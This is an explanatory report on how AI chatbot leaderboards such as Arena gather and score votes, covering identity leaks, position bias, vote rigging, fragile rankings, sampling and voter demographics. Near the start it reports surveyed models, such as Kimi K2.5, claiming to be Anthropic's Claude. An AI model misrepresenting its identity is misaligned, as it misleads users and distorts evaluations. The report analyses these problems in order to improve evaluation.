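A visitor can ask a model who made it, as the script in the 2025 audit did thousands of times. Arena filters out votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity. In January 2026, Arena announced that it had begun applying this and other filters more consistently across all votes. The rankings barely changed, which suggests that the votes the filters had missed hadn't distorted the results much, at least on leaderboards with many votes.

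A filter that looks for a model's real name can miss a false one. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey of 102 models posted on the forum LessWrong, found that 36 claimed to be a different model in response to at least one prompt. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from Moonshot, introduced itself as Anthropic's Claude in reply to "hi". A visitor who admires Claude might then vote for Kimi. Arena could discard every battle in which an answer mentions an AI company, but that would also discard legitimate votes, such as those on answers to a request for a history of OpenAI.

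A model's style can reveal its identity even when its name is hidden. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that a chosen model's answers on Arena could be recognised with more than 95% accuracy. Ordinary visitors probably do much worse, but the models' styles do differ. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, analysed Arena votes and conversations from 2024 and 2025 and found that OpenAI's answers had become easier to read over time, while Anthropic's had become more complex. Answers from OpenAI and Google had also become more assertive, with little change in the assertiveness of Anthropic's.

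Speed is another clue, because a long pause suggests a model that reasons before answering. Caoui found that voters liked reasoning models less than the models' benchmark scores would predict, and attributed this to the wait. But Scale AI's users preferred answers that took longer to load. A site could hide the difference by holding back the faster answer until both are ready, though impatient visitors might leave.

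Recognising a model in even a few battles could change its rank when leaderboard scores are close. Suppose voters recognise a model in 2% of its battles and always vote for it, and it wins half of the rest. Its win rate rises from 50% to 51%, which adds about 7 points to its Arena score. If the voters recognised the model by its style, a filter that searches for names would catch none of these votes.

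Experiments with AI judges also suggest that hiding names has limits, though the results conflict. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), false labels had large effects. Google's Gemini, acting as a judge, raised its preference for text labelled as Claude's from 11% to 51%. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges of medical answers ranked their own models' answers too high by about 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with the names shown. The judges may have recognised their own style, or they may have favoured answers that reflected their own knowledge and mistakes.

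Someone who uses ChatGPT every day may come to like the way it writes and vote for its answers on Arena without guessing which model wrote them. Hiding the models' names can't prevent that, and arguably shouldn't, because the person really does prefer the answer.

### Why the sides must be random

People also tend to favour whatever they see first. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, provided a natural experiment in August 2009, when it stopped listing answers with equal scores by date and began ordering them at random. According to *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019), older answers were up to 30% more likely to be chosen when listed first than when the order was random. The effect grew with the number of answers, so it may be weaker in a battle, which has only two.

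Suppose Arena's voters choose the left-hand answer 53% of the time when two models are equally good. A model that always appeared on the left would gain 21 rating points. If a coin toss decides the sides, each model wins 53% of its battles on the left and 47% on the right, which averages to 50%. After 1,000 battles, a typical imbalance is 516 appearances on one side and 484 on the other, which shifts the rating by less than a point.

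Randomising the sides doesn't remove every effect of position bias, because votes decided by position contain less information about quality. If the left-hand answer won 62% of battles between equally strong models, a true lead of 100 points would be measured as about 94. This is one reason to estimate the bias as well as randomise the sides.

### The biases Arena found in May 2026

Arena corrects for two biases in the battles it makes from ordinary chats: voters favour the left-hand model, and they favour models from the company whose model wrote the earlier messages. With the two terms that Arena announced in May 2026, the Bradley–Terry regression can be written like this:

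log-odds that the left model wins = (ξ_left − ξ_right) + β × D + δ × S

As before, ξ is a model's strength. D is 1 if the battle began as an ordinary chat and 0 otherwise, so β measures the left side's advantage in these battles. A natural definition sets S to 1 if only the left model comes from the same company as the model in the earlier chat, −1 if only the right one does, and 0 otherwise. δ then measures the advantage of coming from that company. Arena named the two added features in its announcement but didn't give the size of either effect.

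The regression can estimate β because the same models appear on both sides. If one model wins 53% of its battles against another when it is on the left and 47% when it is on the right, the regression sets β to 0.12, equivalent to 21 points, and gives the two models equal scores.

To illustrate the company effect, suppose an OpenAI model and a Google model are equally strong. The OpenAI model wins 55% of their battles after a chat with an OpenAI model, 45% after a chat with a Google model and 50% after a chat with any other company's model. Only the earlier messages differ, so in the regression δ accounts for the differences in win rate. Its value is 0.20, or 35 points.

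Placing the answers on random sides would not reduce the company effect, because some companies' models appear in more ordinary chats than others. If 30% of the converted chats began with one company's models and 5% with another's, the first company would gain an average of about 9 points in battles between the two. A popular chatbot would therefore raise the scores of its developer's other models.

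Arena doesn't explain why either bias occurs. People who want to get back to their conversation may just click the first answer. They also know which model they had been talking to, so the company effect may be partly brand loyalty. But a model from the same company may continue the conversation in a more consistent style. If it does continue the conversation better, the added term removes some real quality from the scores, as style control can.

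Battles between a model and itself would measure position bias more cleanly, because any consistent preference for one side must be bias. These battles occasionally happened by accident when Arena ran the same model through two connections. Since October 2025 Arena has removed them from the data, which makes sense for a ranking, but a few thousand deliberate ones would make a good test.

### Can a group of voters move a model?

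Hiding the models' names makes it harder to vote for a particular company, but it doesn't stop someone who can recognise that company's models. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates, using a simulated copy of Arena, that about a thousand dishonest votes could change the ranking if the site had no defences. An earlier version of the paper put the number at a few thousand. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites another estimate by Min and colleagues of a few hundred votes out of 1.7 million.

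These numbers are small because a model's score depends mainly on its own battles, not on the site's total. For a model that has won half of 4,000 battles, 100 extra wins add about 8 points, which could move it up ten places in the middle of the November 2026 board. For a model with 200,000 battles, they add less than a fifth of a point. New models are the most exposed to vote rigging because they have had the fewest battles.

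The researchers told Arena about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with it on defences. As of January 2025, Arena wasn't aware of any attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. That is mildly reassuring, but successful manipulation would be hard to notice, and a high rank is now worth far more to an AI company.

The usual defences are to make voters log in, limit how fast they can vote and look for suspicious patterns. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing with its own small voting site, also checks that visitors are human, sets a minimum reading time and counts only a limited number of votes from each visitor. These checks discourage some honest voters too. The French site compar:IA doesn't require an account, which makes it easy to use in schools, but then only a temporary session number links one person's votes.

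Careless voters can also distort the rankings without meaning to. Open voting sites have few checks on people who vote at random because they don't care about the result, according to *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024). Replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

### Arena's filter for unusual voters

In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns", meaning people whose votes seem arbitrary and unrelated to the quality of the answers. Arena didn't specify in its announcement what test it uses or how many votes it removes. Publishing the exact rule would help people evade the filter, but outsiders can't check whether the filter treats all models fairly without knowing the rule.

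It is hard to tell from voting patterns whether a visitor is reading the answers. Suppose a visitor chooses the left-hand answer in 32 of 40 votes. Someone with no preference for either side would choose it at least that often about once in 11,000 times, so it is reasonable to suspect that the visitor isn't reading. But a site that applied this rule to a million honest people with 40 votes each would still remove about 90 of them. Three votes would be too few for any pattern to be convincing.

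Searching for people who often disagree with the majority is riskier. It could catch someone who votes for one company's models, but it could also flag an expert who notices errors that others miss or a reader who dislikes long answers. Removing these people would make voters look more united than they are and strengthen whatever bias the majority has.

### How two votes changed first place

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they would have to remove from a dataset to change which model ranked first. They didn't add or alter any votes. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the scores to confirm that the order has changed.

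| Dataset | Votes or games removed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Arena's vision leaderboard | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The top two models on Arena were both previews of OpenAI's GPT-4. The second-place model had lost one battle to the model ranked 43rd and another to the model ranked 45th. Removing those two losses moved it into first place.

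An unexpected loss lowers a score more than an expected one, but two losses still change it very little. If the second-placed model had been in 5,000 battles, each of these losses would have lowered its score by about 0.16 points. The leader would then have been only about a third of a point ahead. Since each score had a standard error of about 5 points, the two models were effectively tied, and almost anything could have decided which came first.

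This doesn't show that the two votes were false. An AI judge called both choices atypical, and Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that the voters may have misclicked or not paid attention. But a weak model sometimes gives the better answer, and a search for the most influential votes will naturally turn up surprising ones. Influential results can also be correct, as in the basketball example, where removing 17 games changes the top team even though nobody thinks those games had the wrong winner.

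The ranking on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions, was much harder to change. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and better questions explain this. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because the version with an AI judge was also far more stable than Arena. A larger gap between first and second place is probably part of the reason, since MT-bench had only six models.

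A leaderboard can deal with near-ties by showing a range of possible ranks, as Arena now does. But Huang and colleagues found cases where removing a few votes also changed rankings based on confidence intervals. They suggest asking voters how sure they are. Hesitant votes could then count for less, although confident voters can still be wrong.

### Hidden names and hidden tests

Arena protects the vote by hiding models' names from voters. Keeping a test secret from the public is a separate practice that protects the developer, because nobody else learns how many variants it tried or how badly some of them did. This secrecy allows the selective disclosure that *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticises.

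Arena could keep its codenames during testing and publish the company and score behind each one after voting ended, and the votes would be just as blind. In a blind medical trial, patients don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, but researchers can still register the trial in advance so that they can't quietly drop a disappointing result.

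## How should models, prompts and voters be sampled?

Evaluators should sample models evenly enough that every score is reasonably precise. The prompts and voters should resemble the tasks and people the score is supposed to describe. Arena can decide how often each model appears, but visitors decide whether to come and what to ask.

If a model rarely appears, its score has a wide margin of error and its developer receives few prompts to learn from. If one kind of prompt dominates, models that handle it well rank too high for people with other needs. If one group casts most of the votes, the ranking mostly reflects that group's taste.

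Changing the mix of prompts can reverse a ranking even if neither model changes. Suppose model A beats model B in 65% of battles about programming and 45% of all others. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) puts programming at about 30% of the prompts in an Arena dataset. With that mix, A wins 51% of the battles and leads by 7 rating points. On SEAL Showdown, Scale AI's leaderboard, coding made up 12.4% of prompts. With that mix, A wins 47.5% and trails by about 18 rating points.

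### How often should each model appear?

Under uniform sampling, every model has the same chance of appearing. This is simple and fair, but it spends many votes on pairs whose order is already clear. Chiang and colleagues proposed active sampling, which favours the pairs where another vote would be most informative:

P(a) ∝ √(Σ_a / n_a) − √(Σ_a / (n_a + 1))

Here a is a pair of models, n_a is the number of battles it has had, and Σ_a is the estimated variance of its results. The first term reflects the current uncertainty in the pair's win rate, and the second reflects what it would be after one more vote. If two pairs have equally variable results, one with 100 battles is about eight times as likely to be sampled next as one with 400.

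In a simulation based on Arena's votes, random sampling needed 6,800 votes to estimate the win rates between models to a set precision, and active sampling needed 4,400. For the models' overall scores, the difference was much smaller, at 17,200 votes against 16,400. This is probably because each vote also helps the Bradley–Terry method estimate the scores of models that weren't in the battle. A leaderboard that reports only overall scores therefore needs only slightly more votes with random sampling.

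The researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Arena's practice in early 2025 matched neither method. For each company, they looked for the largest share of one day's battles that included any one of its models. The peak was 34% for Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. For comparison, if Arena had sampled 38 models equally, each would have appeared in about 5% of battles. (The researchers counted roughly that many models still in regular use that spring.)

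These peaks are somewhat exaggerated because each is the highest of many noisy daily figures. The researchers saw only about 150 battles a day, so a model with a steady 10% share would have reached about 15% on its highest day by chance alone. Large companies also release more new models, which need votes quickly. Neither seems enough to explain a tenfold difference.

The totals since 2023 are less sensitive to a single day. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. Including fully open-source models, at 8.8%, brings the share for all open models to 38.6%. This is close to LMArena's own figure of 40.9%, although LMArena objected that the paper had put open models at only 8.8%.

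LMArena said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for visitors. That is a sensible aim for a site that depends on volunteers, who may leave if they keep getting poor answers. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (September 2025) still gave models with high or uncertain scores a higher chance of appearing. Arena now describes a public model's chance as "typically uniform", with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience, but doesn't specify how large these adjustments can be. The rule also doesn't cover unreleased models, which can appear in up to 80% of battles.

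### What can reweighting repair?

In July 2025, Arena improved its reweighting, which gives less weight to kinds of battles that occur more often. Suppose a new model has fought 900 battles against Y and 100 against Z, two rivals of equal strength. It wins 60% of its battles against Y and 40% against Z. Without reweighting, its 580 wins out of 1,000 would put it 56 points above both rivals. If Arena gives each battle against Y one-ninth of the weight of a battle against Z, the two rivals count equally, and the new model's weighted win rate is 50%. Its score is then the same as theirs.

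Reweighting matters because real models do better against some opponents and worse against others than the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If votes followed Bradley–Terry exactly, the new model would do equally well against Y and Z, and reweighting wouldn't change its expected score.

Weighting the votes also makes scores less precise. In the example, half of the new model's score depends on only 100 votes. The 1,000 weighted votes are about as informative as 360 equally weighted ones, so the margin of error grows from ±22 points to ±36. Arena reported wider intervals and more ties after the change, especially on leaderboards with few votes per model, such as vision.

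According to Arena's policy, reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities Arena chooses. This is fair as far as the mix of opponents is concerned, provided every pair of models has some chance of being compared. But reweighting by pair doesn't correct an unrepresentative mix of prompts or voters.

Reweighting votes also does not undo unequal access to data, because it changes only how much each vote counts. In 10,000 battles, a model with a 34% share receives 3,400 prompts and one with a 3.3% share receives 330. If another company hosts the second model, the model's developer may get only a fifth of those, or 66. After reweighting, the first model's developer still has its 3,400 prompts and can train on them.

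Scale AI promises not to give outsiders any of the votes behind its Showdown ranking, or any similar data less than 60 days old. This prevents it from favouring one developer with vote data. But a company that runs its own model presumably still sees the prompts that Showdown sends to that model.

### What happens when models leave?

Arena has to remove some models because their developers shut them down. A removed model's score depends on the prompts people typed while it was active, and the mix of prompts changes over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Russian prompts rose from 1% of Arena's total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model removed in 2023 therefore had little chance to gain or lose votes for its answers in Russian.

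The researchers simulated this problem with four models and two kinds of task. The first 1,000 battles mostly involved one kind, and the next 1,000 mostly involved the other. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind of task but only 20% on the second. When the researchers removed D halfway through, B and another model ranked too high, while D and the fourth model ranked too low.

When only B and D are compared, B wins 55% of the time and leads by 35 points if both tasks are equally common, but its lead grows to 382 points if only the first task is used. The researchers chose these win rates, so the simulation shows how removals can distort a ranking but not how much they have distorted Arena's.

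Real votes suggest that old comparisons often remain useful. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* followed 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters became harsher, and in 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. That share is an average, so it could hide gains or losses by some models on particular kinds of prompt. Keeping a few unchanged models in battles would let Arena check for such changes.

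Removals can also weaken the links between models. The Bradley–Terry model requires that, for any division of the models into two groups, each group has beaten the other at least once, so a chain of shared opponents is not enough. If new models won every battle against old ones, the estimated gap between them would grow without limit. The audit's second simulation restricted which of seven models could meet, and the bottom four were ranked in the wrong order.

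They didn't show that Arena's real network had split into unconnected groups of models, and a split seems unlikely with millions of votes. Arena also keeps using battles against models it no longer lists, so a removed model can still link others.

The stronger complaint was that Arena had almost stopped showing many models without notice. Its code listed 47 of the audit's 243 public models as retired, but the researchers found 205 that had been quietly sidelined in this way. The two groups must overlap by 9 to 47 models, so between 158 and 196 inactive models were missing from the official list. About 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones had become inactive, compared with 80% of proprietary models. The comparison doesn't account for the models' age or strength, so it is weak evidence of bias against open models.

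Arena now keeps its promised list of retired models on GitHub. Scale AI goes further by promising 30 days' notice and a visible countdown before it removes a model from its leaderboard.

### Which prompts should count?

Some visitors type the same prompts, such as "hi", over and over. Since July 2025, Arena has counted how often each exact prompt appears and kept only a limited number of battles for each of the most frequent 0.5%. This limit removes about 10% of votes, keeps a few popular prompts from having too much influence, and makes training on them less useful to developers.

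The method misses prompts that differ by a word or a comma. When the audit's researchers removed duplicates and near-duplicates from the prompts that Cohere had received, the number of prompts fell by 20% on average and by 26.5% in the worst month. About 30% of each month's prompts are not fresh, though LMArena argues that developers can't prepare models for its test because about 70% are fresh.

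Removing repeated prompts isn't always right. If thousands of people ask a chatbot the same question, a score meant to describe everyday use should reflect that. The case for removing repeats is stronger when they come from people testing models with a well-known puzzle.

Evaluators can also rank models separately on the prompts that matter most. In November 2025, Arena introduced an Expert leaderboard based on the 5.5% of prompts that showed the most specialised and demanding reasoning, compared with about a third of all prompts in its older Hard category. Arena reports that expert prompts separate the models more clearly. Wider gaps between models also make a ranking more stable. When Huang and colleagues removed the second-placed model from their Arena data, the gap below the leader widened, and they had to drop 38 votes instead of two to change first place.

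However, a model with 4,000 votes would have only about 220 on expert prompts, which would widen its margin of error from about ±11 points to ±46. Someone who submits an expert prompt also may not be an expert, since a patient can paste in a specialist's report and ask what it means.

The mix of prompts changed again in May 2026, when Arena began counting votes from the battles it inserts into ordinary chats. These battles start mid-conversation and have longer, harder prompts, with more coding and more detailed instructions. A model that is good at long coding sessions could therefore gain points without improving. Arena also added these votes from the previous two months, which shifted some scores.

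Visitors can skip the battles inserted into chats but can't call a tie, which can also affect scores. Suppose that in ordinary battles one model wins 40%, loses 30% and ties 30%. If each tie counts as half a win, it scores 55% and leads by 35 rating points. If everyone who would have called a tie skips instead, it wins 57% of the remaining votes and leads by 50 points. Separate scores for ordinary and inserted battles would show how much of the change in a model's score came from the inserted ones.

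### Who are the voters?

Arena's voters are self-selected and unpaid. LMArena argues that not paying them makes their votes better because people judge answers to questions they care about. But this doesn't show that the voters resemble chatbot users in general.

Scale AI draws its voters from Outlier, its platform for contributors who help with AI data. These voters aren't paid to vote. A Scale product manager told Bloomberg that the attraction is free access to expensive models (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025). The French government's compar:IA site attracts volunteers, many through schools and universities.

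| Site | What it records about voters | Rankings by group of voters |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | In its 2023–2024 data, a code based on the network address | No; it groups prompts by language and occupation |
| SEAL Showdown | Verified country, education, profession, language and age | Yes |
| compar:IA | A temporary session number | No |

Scale AI allows one account per person, and people with fewer than 20 battles cast 95.3% of the votes, so a few enthusiasts can't dominate the results. But its voters are not typical of the public. Their median age is 31, 7.4% are 55 or older, and 88.6% have been to college or are there now.

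compar:IA protects privacy by recording very little, but this means that nobody can correct for who takes part. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that its visitors are probably more interested in AI than most people. About 89% of the prompts are in French, and science, technology and education account for 32% of the topics, perhaps because of its use in schools. Professional tasks are probably rare, since the site may publish whatever people type.

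If voters' ages are known, weighting can correct an age imbalance. Suppose 55% of people under 55 prefer model X, while 60% of older people prefer model Y. If 7% of voters are 55 or older, X wins 54% of the votes. In a population where 35% are that old, Y would win narrowly. Giving each older voter a weight of 5 and each younger voter a weight of 0.7 produces the right result, but 1,000 votes weighted this way are only as informative as about 450 unweighted ones. Weighting by age also can't correct for voters who differ from other people their age. Older voters on an AI site, for example, may be unusually keen on technology.

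Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) used this kind of weighting in the HUMAINE study, reported in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They work for Prolific, the recruitment site, which benefits if developers want more representative samples. They asked 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models, and adjusted the results to match census data. Each person had to exchange at least three messages with both models before choosing.

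A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 or older. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

Some of this is random error, because each group made only about 130 to 190 comparisons per AI model, which on their own would give margins of error of 50 to 60 Arena points. Petrova and colleagues reduced this error with a statistical model that also uses other groups' votes on each AI model. The groups were of similar size, so chance probably doesn't explain why age mattered about twice as much as ethnicity or politics.

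Profession seems to matter too. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 100,000 Showdown battles and found that people in different professions preferred different models. Their requests also differed, with lawyers often asking for drafts and people in science and engineering asking for help with problems. To find out whether two groups have different tastes, researchers need to show them the same prompts and answers.

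### A small controlled study

A team choosing between four models can control all three kinds of balance without a large public website. It could start with 100 prompts, 25 for each of four tasks its users need. Every model answers every prompt, so none gets easier questions than another. The four models make six pairs, so the 100 prompts give 600 pairs of answers to judge.

The team shows each pair of answers in both orders to balance out position bias. Three people judge each order: one under 35, one aged 35 to 54, and one 55 or older. That makes 3,600 votes. Nobody judges the same pair of answers twice or casts more than 20 votes, so the study needs at least 180 people, and no one supplies more than 0.6% of the votes. If each vote takes four minutes and the team pays £9 an hour, as Petrova and colleagues did, the votes cost £2,160 before any recruitment fees.

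Each pair of models would get 600 votes, but these come from only 100 prompts. Six people judging the same answers will tend to agree, so their votes give less information than votes on six different prompts. If the correlation between their votes is 0.3, the 600 votes give about as much information as 240 independent ones. The margin of error on the win rate is then ±6.3 percentage points, and a lead of less than about 44 Arena points could easily be chance. Spreading the same 600 votes over 300 prompts, with one vote for each order of the two answers, would reduce the margin to ±4.6 percentage points. But with only two votes per pair of answers, the team would learn less about how much people disagree.

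Before anyone votes, the team should write down which result matters most, how it will count ties, which voters it will exclude and whether it will adjust for length. It should also fix the number of votes, so that nobody can stop when a favourite is ahead. Otherwise the team could calculate the scores several ways and report the most flattering version, which is another form of selection bias. Even without this bias, comparing all six pairs of four equally good models has roughly a one-in-four chance of producing at least one "clear" difference. The plan should therefore name one main comparison or use wider margins of error for all six.
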